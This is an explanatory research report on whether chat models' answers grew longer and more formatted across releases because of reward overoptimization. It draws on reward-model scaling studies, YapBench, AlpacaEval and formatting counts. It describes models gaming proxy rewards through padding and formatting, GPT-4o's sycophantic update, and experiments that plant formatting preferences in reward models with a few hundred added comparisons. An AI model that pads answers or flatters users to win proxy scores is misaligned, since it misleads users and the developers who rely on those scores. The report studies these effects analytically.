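# Longer and more formatted answers across chat model releases as evidence of reward overoptimization

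## How preference training could make chat models wordier

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. In much of this further training, a person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer then adjusts the chat model to write more answers like the winners. Both kinds of judge tend to pick longer answers and answers with more formatting, such as headers, bold text, lists and emoji. Researchers use the term length bias when a judge favours the longer answer by more than its added content is worth.

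The typical length and formatting of answers can shift from one release of a model family to the next, a change called drift in this report. Answers may grow wordier because of overoptimization, which means training so hard on an imperfect measure of quality that the measure keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. They may also grow longer because newer models have more worth saying. Telling these two causes apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

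### From comparisons to a reward model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a method that later developers adapted. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. Contractors also ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so a dataset of about 33,000 prompts yielded several times as many comparisons. Two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time. The disagreements were presumably over close calls or matters of taste, where a tidy layout or an extra paragraph could easily sway the choice.

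The next step turns comparisons into a score. A reward model is a language model with an altered output: it takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually link that number to people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns many pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. If answers A and B have strengths r_A and r_B, then

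P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters until the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

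This procedure doesn't distinguish the reason for a choice from a feature that happened to come with it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so longer answers will tend to win even among readers who care only about information. The association can be weak in the raw data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. But a reward model can exaggerate it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an improvement made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

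Reward models can also favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose but only 49.5%, about chance, when it was concise. The other four all did better when the correct solution was the concise one. Whether preference training makes answers longer therefore depends on the reward model and probably on the kind of question.

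### From scores to a changed chat model

With a reward model in hand, the developer can run reinforcement learning. The chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the chat model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximize was

score − β log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

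The average of that log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far training has moved a model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. OpenAI included the penalty to limit overoptimization.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result. For any reward r, the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a scaling factor for the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

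r = β log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both answers in a comparison share a prompt. The developer can therefore train the chat model directly on pairs. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. The model's probabilities still imply a reward, and if chosen answers tend to be long, length can enter that reward in the same way as before.

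Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows answers to the same question from two versions of the open model Tülu 3. The version trained only to imitate example answers produced four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, the answer contained five numbered points, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges, with bold labels throughout. Lambert judges that the two answers contain similar information. The answer grew even though the developers had used a form of DPO with a control on length.

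### AI judges and leaderboards as further targets

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better. This AI judge can label training pairs or replace a reward model, but it has its own biases. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4, a common judge, tends to prefer verbose answers.

Public leaderboards use similar judgments to rank models after training. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with a baseline's, and Chatbot Arena lets members of the public vote between two anonymous models. A developer who tunes a model until it does well on a leaderboard, or who trains several candidates and releases the one that ranks highest, is using the leaderboard as another training target. Lambert describes a series of models from 2023 and 2024 that made large gains on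 AI-judged tests such as AlpacaEval without proportional gains on Chatbot Arena. The developers of one, which had 7 billion parameters, reported better results than GPT-4's. However, the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, chose a final version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over candidates that AI judges rated higher.

A leaderboard can reveal overoptimization only where its judges have different weaknesses from the judges whose preferences were used in training. If both sets of judges favour longer answers, the leaderboard score rises along with the training score, and outsiders see no sign of a problem in the results.

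Commercial developers combine many training signals, which makes it harder to trace the source of any one habit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written guidelines and whether users like the answer, and says the relative weights of these signals shape the final behaviour. In April 2025, the company added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes, and GPT-4o became markedly more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited this behaviour. Its offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it.

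### Proxy reward, gold reward and the 2022 study

The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and the gold reward is the real quality that score stands in for. Overoptimization is a gap between the two. In *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model also gets its higher proxy scores on new prompts. The problem in that case is what the proxy measures.

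Researchers can't measure the gold reward directly, and asking people to judge answers at every stage of training costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth of those for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

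They did this in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. Either way the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

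reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly that gain decays (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

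One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Scores on single prompts are noisy, and the gold score on this one had recovered by 30,000 samples. The gold score's rise and fall is clear only in averages over many prompts.

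Larger proxies and more comparison data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. In this set-up it acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

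If the proxy's errors were simple random noise, selecting on the proxy would waste some effort, but the gold reward would still rise slowly. For the gold reward to fall, the errors must be more systematic, such as those that appear when answers leave the range of the training data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A footnote adds that overlong answers from optimized models were "a real issue that we have observed" in other experiments of the same kind. The study charted scores but not length, so it supports the general mechanism more than the specific claim about wordiness.

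Its gold reward was also only another model, but Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same pattern with human labelers in 2020. Labelers preferred lightly optimized summaries to the starting model's, but under heavy optimization their approval fell until the reward model's scores ran opposite to their choices. Overoptimization also occurs with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, and found that win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell with more optimization. Some runs did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. Adding a correction for length did not eliminate the problem.

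The most recent study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. It repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, prompts from Chatbot Arena and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the attainable gain by only about 22%, constants aside. Preference data stops providing useful guidance fairly quickly, and a developer who keeps optimizing past that point risks moving along the falling part of the curve.

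### A worked example

Suppose an answer of L hundred words has a real value of V = 10L − L². Extra words add value up to 500 words and reduce it after that. Suppose also that the proxy reward adds a bonus for length, so that R = V + 4L. Huang and colleagues also write biased rewards as an underlying reward plus a term that depends only on length.

| Length in words | Real value V | Proxy reward R |
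|---|---|---|
| 300 | 21 | 33 |
| 500 | 25 | 45 |
| 700 | 21 | 49 |
| 900 | 9 | 45 |

Up to 500 words, score and value rise together, so training on R does what the developer wants. Value peaks at 500 words, but R's score keeps rising until 700, so training continues to lengthen answers. Those extra 200 words add 4 points of score and remove 4 points of value. On the developer's chart, the score improves steadily throughout, but the 700-word answer is worth no more to the reader than the 300-word one.

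Suppose voters on a leaderboard share the bias and choose according to R, with ten points of R equal to one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. The 700-word version would then beat the 500-word version in about 60% of votes. An adjustment that held length fixed would remove this lead and leave a tie. A tie is closer to the truth than a win, but the 700-word version is less valuable, and the adjustment hides that loss because the added length caused it.

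A correction for length can also remove too much. The one that Huang and colleagues propose assumes that, on average, real quality does not vary with length. In the example it does, so subtracting everything connected with length would discard real improvement below 500 words.

### What outsiders can infer from released text

Outsiders never see V or R for a commercial chat model. They see the answers, and answers can grow longer for several reasons that have nothing to do with a faulty reward:

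- Users may bring harder tasks to newer models. Planning a software migration takes more text than finding a synonym.
- Developers increasingly train models to reason through problems with checkable answers, and some of the step-by-step style may carry over into ordinary replies.
- People may really want more. Lambert argues that average users often like longer, more complete answers, and that style is bound up with the information it carries. Starling Beta, a 2024 model, rose ten places on Chatbot Arena with longer answers that, in Lambert's view, helped the people rating them.
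- Companies make product decisions. They can alter a model's manner overnight through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI did so to dampen GPT-4o's flattery before it withdrew the April 2025 update.

Answers that stay the same length across releases don't rule out reward overoptimization, because a developer who penalizes length may shift the problem to something harder to detect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized length during training and got shorter answers, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

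If overoptimization made answers longer, careful readers should find that the extra sentences repeat, pad or decorate, and that cutting them removes little of value. When both predictions hold, they distinguish overoptimization from rival explanations such as harder tasks or better reasoning, under which cutting the extra text would remove something people needed.

The overoptimization explanation also predicts that a model's lead in preference tests shrinks when analysts control for style. In an early check of this kind, Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over a version trained only to imitate human summaries. After adjusting for length, the larger model's win rate against the human-written summaries fell by about five percentage points, to about 65%. A smaller lead is weak evidence on its own, though, because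 controlling for style would also shrink the lead if readers voted for structure that helped them.

The overoptimization explanation also predicts no matching gain on independent measures, such as mathematics or coding problems with checkable answers. The evidence on this is mixed. Lambert cites the developers of Qwen, a Chinese model family, who reported in 2023 that DPO improved human preference scores but lowered benchmark results. In Tülu 3, the same stage of training made the model chattier but also better at mathematics, coding and following instructions. Even flat benchmark scores leave some doubt, because a mathematics test measures little of what makes advice about a lease or a recipe useful.

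## Measured length and formatting across successive releases

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models on YapBench, a set of questions that can be answered in one word, so a paragraph is hard to justify. The total counts some models twice because they ran with reasoning both on and off. Since every model gets the same questions, harder tasks can't be the reason if newer models write more than older ones.

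### Excess text where a short answer will do

YapBench has 304 English prompts. Sixty have little or no meaning, such as a row of dots, the word "help" or the number 42, and call for a brief request to clarify. Another 126 are factual questions with one short answer, such as who wrote *1984*. The remaining 118 ask for a single line of code or one computer command. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply they judged correct, clear and sufficient. They rewrote or dropped prompts when they kept disagreeing about what that reply should be.

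A model's score on one prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the minimal reply. With L for the length of the model's reply and B for the length of the minimal one,

excess = max(0, L − B)

The overall score, the YapIndex, averages the medians for the three kinds of prompt:

YapIndex = (median excess on vague prompts + median excess on factual questions + median excess on one-line code) / 3

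For example, the freezing point of water in Celsius takes one character to state, "0". A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about pressure and impurities is 147 characters long, so it scores 146, the number of extra characters. Using medians keeps a few very long replies from dominating the result. Equal weighting gives the 60 vague prompts as much influence as the 126 factual questions, which affects the results for OpenAI's recent models.

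GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest index, at 22.7. GPT-4 scored 51.2, and GPT-5.2, among the newest models in the test, scored 86.8. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had the highest score, at 1,427. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only the planet's name. Gemini 3 Pro named Jupiter and added facts about its mass, diameter and the number of Earths that would fit inside it.

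Those three OpenAI scores look like steady growth, but the pattern across all developers is much weaker. Borisov and colleagues plotted the index against release date for the 57 models whose dates they had, and found a correlation of r = 0.21. Squaring r shows that release date accounts for about 4% of the variance in the index. The usual significance test gives

t = 0.21 × √(55 / (1 − 0.21²)) ≈ 1.59

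which corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.12. In other words, if wordiness and release date were unrelated, a sample of this size would still show a correlation at least this strong about one time in eight. A 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.45. Even these figures are generous to the trend, because they treat the 57 models as independent, and models from one developer probably share much of their training data and methods.

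The full sequence of OpenAI's main models also looks different from the three scores above. The figures are median excess characters.

| Model | YapIndex | Vague prompts | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 252.5 | 78.5 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 168.0 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 328 |
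| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 111.8 | 214 | 44 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

The index for OpenAI's models rises steeply up to GPT-4 Turbo and then falls by about two thirds. Nearly all of that rise and fall comes from the coding prompts, where GPT-4 Turbo added about 600 characters of explanation to a one-line answer and GPT-5.2 added 21. Over the same span, the excess on vague prompts more than doubled, but the average hides this increase. Factual questions barely contributed at any point. The three GPT-5 models have overlapping margins of error, so their order means little.

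Scores in other families moved in both directions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 199.7 in version 3.5 to 285.0 in version 4.5, while the smaller Claude Haiku fell from 401.2 to 333.2 between the same versions. Google's Gemini Pro fell from 539.8 in version 2.5 to 226.0 in the preview of version 3, while Gemini Flash-Lite rose from 227.7 in version 2.0 to 476.2 in version 2.5. The GLM models changed most, falling from 1,427 in version 4.5 to 930.7 in 4.6 and 66.3 in 4.7. A developer can evidently remove most of this excess within two releases.

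Several design choices limit what these scores can show about drift. YapBench leaves markdown characters out of its count, so a reply that gains bold type and bullet points but no words scores the same as before. The researchers sent prompts without a system prompt, though a company's own app normally supplies one. They didn't check whether replies were correct, reasoning that nearly any model can answer such easy prompts. They also didn't ask readers which reply they preferred. A reader who wants the freezing point in Celsius might welcome the Fahrenheit figure too, so excess text suggests padding but doesn't prove it. Because every prompt calls for brevity, YapBench can't show whether answers to a request for advice or a lesson plan have grown.

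### GPT-4 snapshots on a fixed set of instructions

AlpacaEval covers some of that missing ground. It uses a fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people asked an early public demo of a chat model, and typical answers run well past 1,000 characters. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, list the mean answer length of each model on the leaderboard as of March 2024, including three dated snapshots of GPT-4:

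| GPT-4 snapshot | Mean answer length in characters | Change from the previous snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (0314) | 1,371 | |
| June 2023 (0613) | 1,140 | −17% |
| November 2023 (1106-preview) | 2,049 | +80% |

The instructions never changed, so the differences must come from the models. The November snapshot belongs to the GPT-4 Turbo line, so AlpacaEval and YapBench both show OpenAI's sharpest growth in length from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, the clearest case of growth in any of these series. They agree even though AlpacaEval uses open-ended instructions and YapBench uses prompts that need only a one-line answer.

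The cause of the changes in length is harder to establish. The AI judge preferred the March snapshot's answers to the baseline's 22.1% of the time, but preferred the June snapshot's shorter answers only 15.8% of the time. This 6.3-point gap narrows to 5.1 points in the length-controlled win rates, which estimate the result for answers of equal length. The November snapshot was the baseline, so its score is 50% by definition and provides no separate evidence.

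*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, reports that human voters also made the November model the site's top-rated model when it arrived. Either a better model or a longer-winded one that exploited voters' taste for length would have risen in this way.

The dip between March and June 2023 shows that drift can go in either direction within months. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared ChatGPT versions from those two months and found that they behaved differently on several tasks, although the product name had not changed. Providers can redirect undated model names to newer versions, and most names in YapBench are undated. The GPT-3.5 Turbo that scored so well there may therefore not be the version that OpenAI first released.

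Answers from Anthropic's models also grew longer on AlpacaEval. Claude 2's averaged 1,069 characters, while Claude 3 Opus's averaged 1,388 and Claude 3 Sonnet's 1,420, an increase of about a third. However, among the leaderboard's top 15 models, the longest answers came from open models that small developers had tuned on AI-judged preferences. One such version of Mistral averaged 2,616 characters, well above GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's bias towards length.

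### Benchmark answers and hidden reasoning

Answer length has grown fastest on questions with checkable answers. In spring 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI published *LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time*, an analysis that measured length in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that Epoch AI found mean output grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and about 5 a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before giving a final answer. Reasoning models wrote about eight times as many tokens as the others.

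These rates can't apply to everyday replies. At 2.2 times a year, answers would be nearly five times as long after two years, and YapBench shows no such growth on short questions. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since Epoch AI's data come from tests such as competition mathematics and advanced science questions, where a model that writes out its working often does better.

On a set of mock problems for a school mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 593 tokens per answer and solved 8% of the problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, averaged 1,436 tokens, 2.4 times as many, and solved 22%. If the extra text contains the steps that led to correct answers, it serves a purpose beyond presentation, although newer training may also have raised accuracy for other reasons.

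Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that extended reasoning increases Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by a further 10 to 20 times. Counting this reasoning together with final answers would show a large increase in length that many users would never see. The two also need to be treated separately because a judge who sees only the final answer can't reward a model for the length of its hidden reasoning.

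Reasoning might still make final answers longer if its step-by-step style carried over. YapBench partly tests this, because Borisov and colleagues ran some models with and without reasoning and counted only the final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97.0 without reasoning and 99.2 with it, and GPT-5.2 scored 86.8 and 89.8, differences far smaller than the margins of error. With reasoning on, Qwen-Plus's excess tripled from 267.3 to 800.3, while DeepSeek V3.2's halved from 426.2 to 215.0. Reasoning therefore has no consistent effect on visible length for these prompts. The comparison can't rule out a lasting effect of reasoning training, since a model keeps that training when a user switches the mode off.

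Long output isn't always needed for accuracy. DatologyAI compared 14 small models that answer questions about images, using 20 benchmarks. The wordiest, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 1,284 tokens per response and got 70.4% right. DatologyAI's own model of the same size averaged about 30 tokens and got 69.1% right. Ordinary wordiness didn't improve accuracy on any group of tasks. Worked reasoning helped on four of eight groups among models with 2 billion parameters, but on only one of eight among those with 4 billion. DatologyAI sells the kind of data curation that it credits for the short answers, and these models are much smaller than the leading chatbots.

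### Length changes without a new release

Fixed prompts matter because the length of answers in real use can shift while a model stays the same. Chen and colleagues checked this with 40 models on Chatbot Arena whose versions were fixed, either because the developer had dated and frozen them or because their parameters were public. For each model, they estimated the monthly trend in answer length, controlling for the opposing model, the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English.

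Only eight of the 40 models passed the test for stable length. The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was one of them, with a trend of −0.1% a month over 13 months. Answers from Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, grew 5.9% a month for almost four months and were about a quarter longer by the end. Answers from Claude 3 Opus shrank 3.2% a month for more than five months. Trends were upward for 25 models and downward for 15, though many were too small to separate from noise.

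Users may have brought different questions, or the site may have changed settings such as the limit on answer length. A comparison of live conversations before and after a release could therefore show a 20% difference that had little to do with the new model. Changing questions can't explain the 80% jump between GPT-4 snapshots on AlpacaEval, because every model received the same 805 instructions.

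User complaints are an even weaker guide to whether answers have grown longer. Chen and colleagues found that voters became harder to please. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose when they followed the same voters over time. If people's standards change this much, more complaints about long-winded answers could as easily come from less patient readers as from longer answers.

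### Headings, lists, bold text and em dashes

There are fewer measurements of formatting over time than of length. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five developers to write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. In a second round, the prompt told the models to write flowing prose with no markdown. Most models wrote ten essays under each set of instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three. Freeburg counted headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists together as markdown features, and counted em dashes separately. All figures below are per 1,000 words, so they measure how densely a model formats its text, regardless of length.

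| Model | Markdown features | Em dashes | Em dashes when told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
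| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

OpenAI's models form the best sequence for comparing releases. Markdown use rose slightly from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and had disappeared by GPT-5.4, while em dash use more than doubled and then fell by almost 90%. Freeburg thinks the fall suggests that OpenAI identified the habit and trained it away, and cites a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about adjusting em dashes to suit users. Claude Opus 4.6 also used far less markdown than the two older Claude models, but the three belong to different size classes, so the difference may not reflect a change over time.

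Freeburg argues that models' em dashes are a remnant of markdown. On this account, models learn from web text that uses dashes and other marks to divide a page into parts, and they keep using em dashes when told to avoid formatting because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation. The table gives this idea mixed support. GPT-4.1 kept most of its em dashes when told to avoid markdown, as Freeburg's argument predicts. But Claude Opus 4.6 used almost no markdown and more em dashes than any model except GPT-4.1, while GPT-4o Mini used plenty of markdown and fewer than half as many em dashes. Em dash counts are therefore a poor substitute for counts of lists and headings. They are also a poor measure of excess, since eight published essays by people ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a mean of 3.23.

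Freeburg tested Llama 3.1 8B from before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The earlier version produced 28 markdown features in about 8,200 words, and the later one produced 5 in about 9,200. Meta's training thus reduced formatting in these essays, whereas the DPO stage of Tülu 3 turned plain paragraphs into labelled lists in Lambert's example. Whether training for human preferences adds or removes formatting seems to depend on what a developer's data and judges reward, and perhaps on the task, since most readers don't expect bullet points in an essay. GPT-5.4's score of zero on essays doesn't show how often it uses lists when someone asks for travel tips.

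For OpenAI's models, both measures rose and later fell. Excess length on short prompts began falling after GPT-4 Turbo, and markdown in essays only after GPT-4.1. A constant reward for length and structure would not produce this pattern unless something else counteracted it, such as a penalty on length, different comparison data or a product decision. Neither decline shows that the underlying reward became more accurate. Lamparth and colleagues found that a penalty on length can shift the problem into overconfidence, which neither YapBench nor Freeburg's counts would measure.

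The measurements also have gaps in the periods and features they cover. The AlpacaEval lengths stop in March 2024. YapBench's published table stops in December 2025, although its developers maintain a live leaderboard for later models, and Freeburg's tests ended in March 2026. None of these studies counts emoji, and Freeburg's single total for markdown can't show whether bold text grew while lists declined. The studies also don't track length and formatting together in the same answers across releases, so they can't show whether a model that writes less also formats less, or uses more headings and bullets in a shorter reply.

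## Training experiments that reproduce the drift

Unlike counts of words and lists across releases, training experiments can show why a model changed, at least for the models studied. Researchers choose the reward, keep the starting model and prompts fixed, and compare answers from before and after training.

### Longer answers from reinforcement learning

An early set of experiments came from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three collections of comparisons:

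- WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, and people picked the better answer in each pair.
- Stack contains answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, where upvotes decide which answer counts as better.
- RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

For each collection, the researchers fitted a reward model and then trained the chat model against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Answers grew longer in all three settings, and reward scores rose too.

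To separate the two effects, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 98% of the gain came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for the smallest share of the gain on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

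They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

score = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer scores 1 at the target length and 0.5 at half that length, regardless of its content. A panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
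| Mean tokens after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Training with a reward based only on length worked about as well as training with one fitted to thousands of comparisons. The tendency of AI judges to favour long answers can't fully explain this result. When the researchers kept the longest of every eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

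Training for length evidently changed more than the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and led the model to lengthen its answers by adding description. Without the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Some of the added text may therefore have been useful. Even so, a better win rate after preference training doesn't show that the reward model had learned to recognize good content.

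### Small imbalances in the data, large changes in the answers

The comparisons favored long answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues recorded the reward model's confidence in each pair of answers over the course of training. On most pairs it stayed near zero, meaning the model had learned little about which answer was better. The model became confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were mainly on pairs where the longer answer had lost. It relied on length because length was easier to learn than other patterns.

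The researchers also rebalanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this removed the reward model's correlation with length. A chat model trained with this reward model averaged 148 tokens, below its starting length of 203, and beat the ordinary PPO model in 57% of comparisons. Only the data had changed, so the original data must have caused the earlier growth in length. But rebalancing didn't work on RLCD, where the correlation stayed at 0.62, or on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%. That drop suggests that the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length.

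DPO has the same problem. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data. The preferred answers in that data averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. They were even longer when the model was allowed to move further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues had proposed this kind of extrapolation beyond the training data as a cause of overoptimization.

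### Planted preferences for bold text and lists

Formatting received less attention until Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested it with matched pairs in *From Lists to Emojis*. For each formatting feature, they collected 200 answers that contained it and made copies without it. A judge with no preference would pick the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emoji |
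|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX, 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Most of these judges strongly favoured bold text, but they disagreed about emoji. Training against Skywork-Critic would lead a model to use more emoji, while training against FsfairX would lead it to use fewer. GPT-4 Turbo also favoured exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone.

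People showed the same preferences, but less strongly. In about 50,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of losing ones. In AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, 42.8% of winning answers and 16.8% of losing ones contained it. Because these answers differed in more than formatting, the better ones may simply have used more bold text.

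Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained reward models to prefer certain formatting. They began with about 71,600 comparisons and removed every pair that contained the feature under study. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. Adding 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, raised it to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. A developer could introduce such a preference without noticing, because a few hundred comparisons are easy to miss in a large dataset.

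The researchers ran DPO on Llama 3 8B using scores from four reward models: one with no planted preference, one that favoured bold text, one that favoured lists and one that favoured both. All four runs increased the share of answers with bold text and the share with lists, even though the starting model already used both heavily. The increase under the first reward model shows that deleting formatted examples from the data doesn't make a reward model neutral about formatting.

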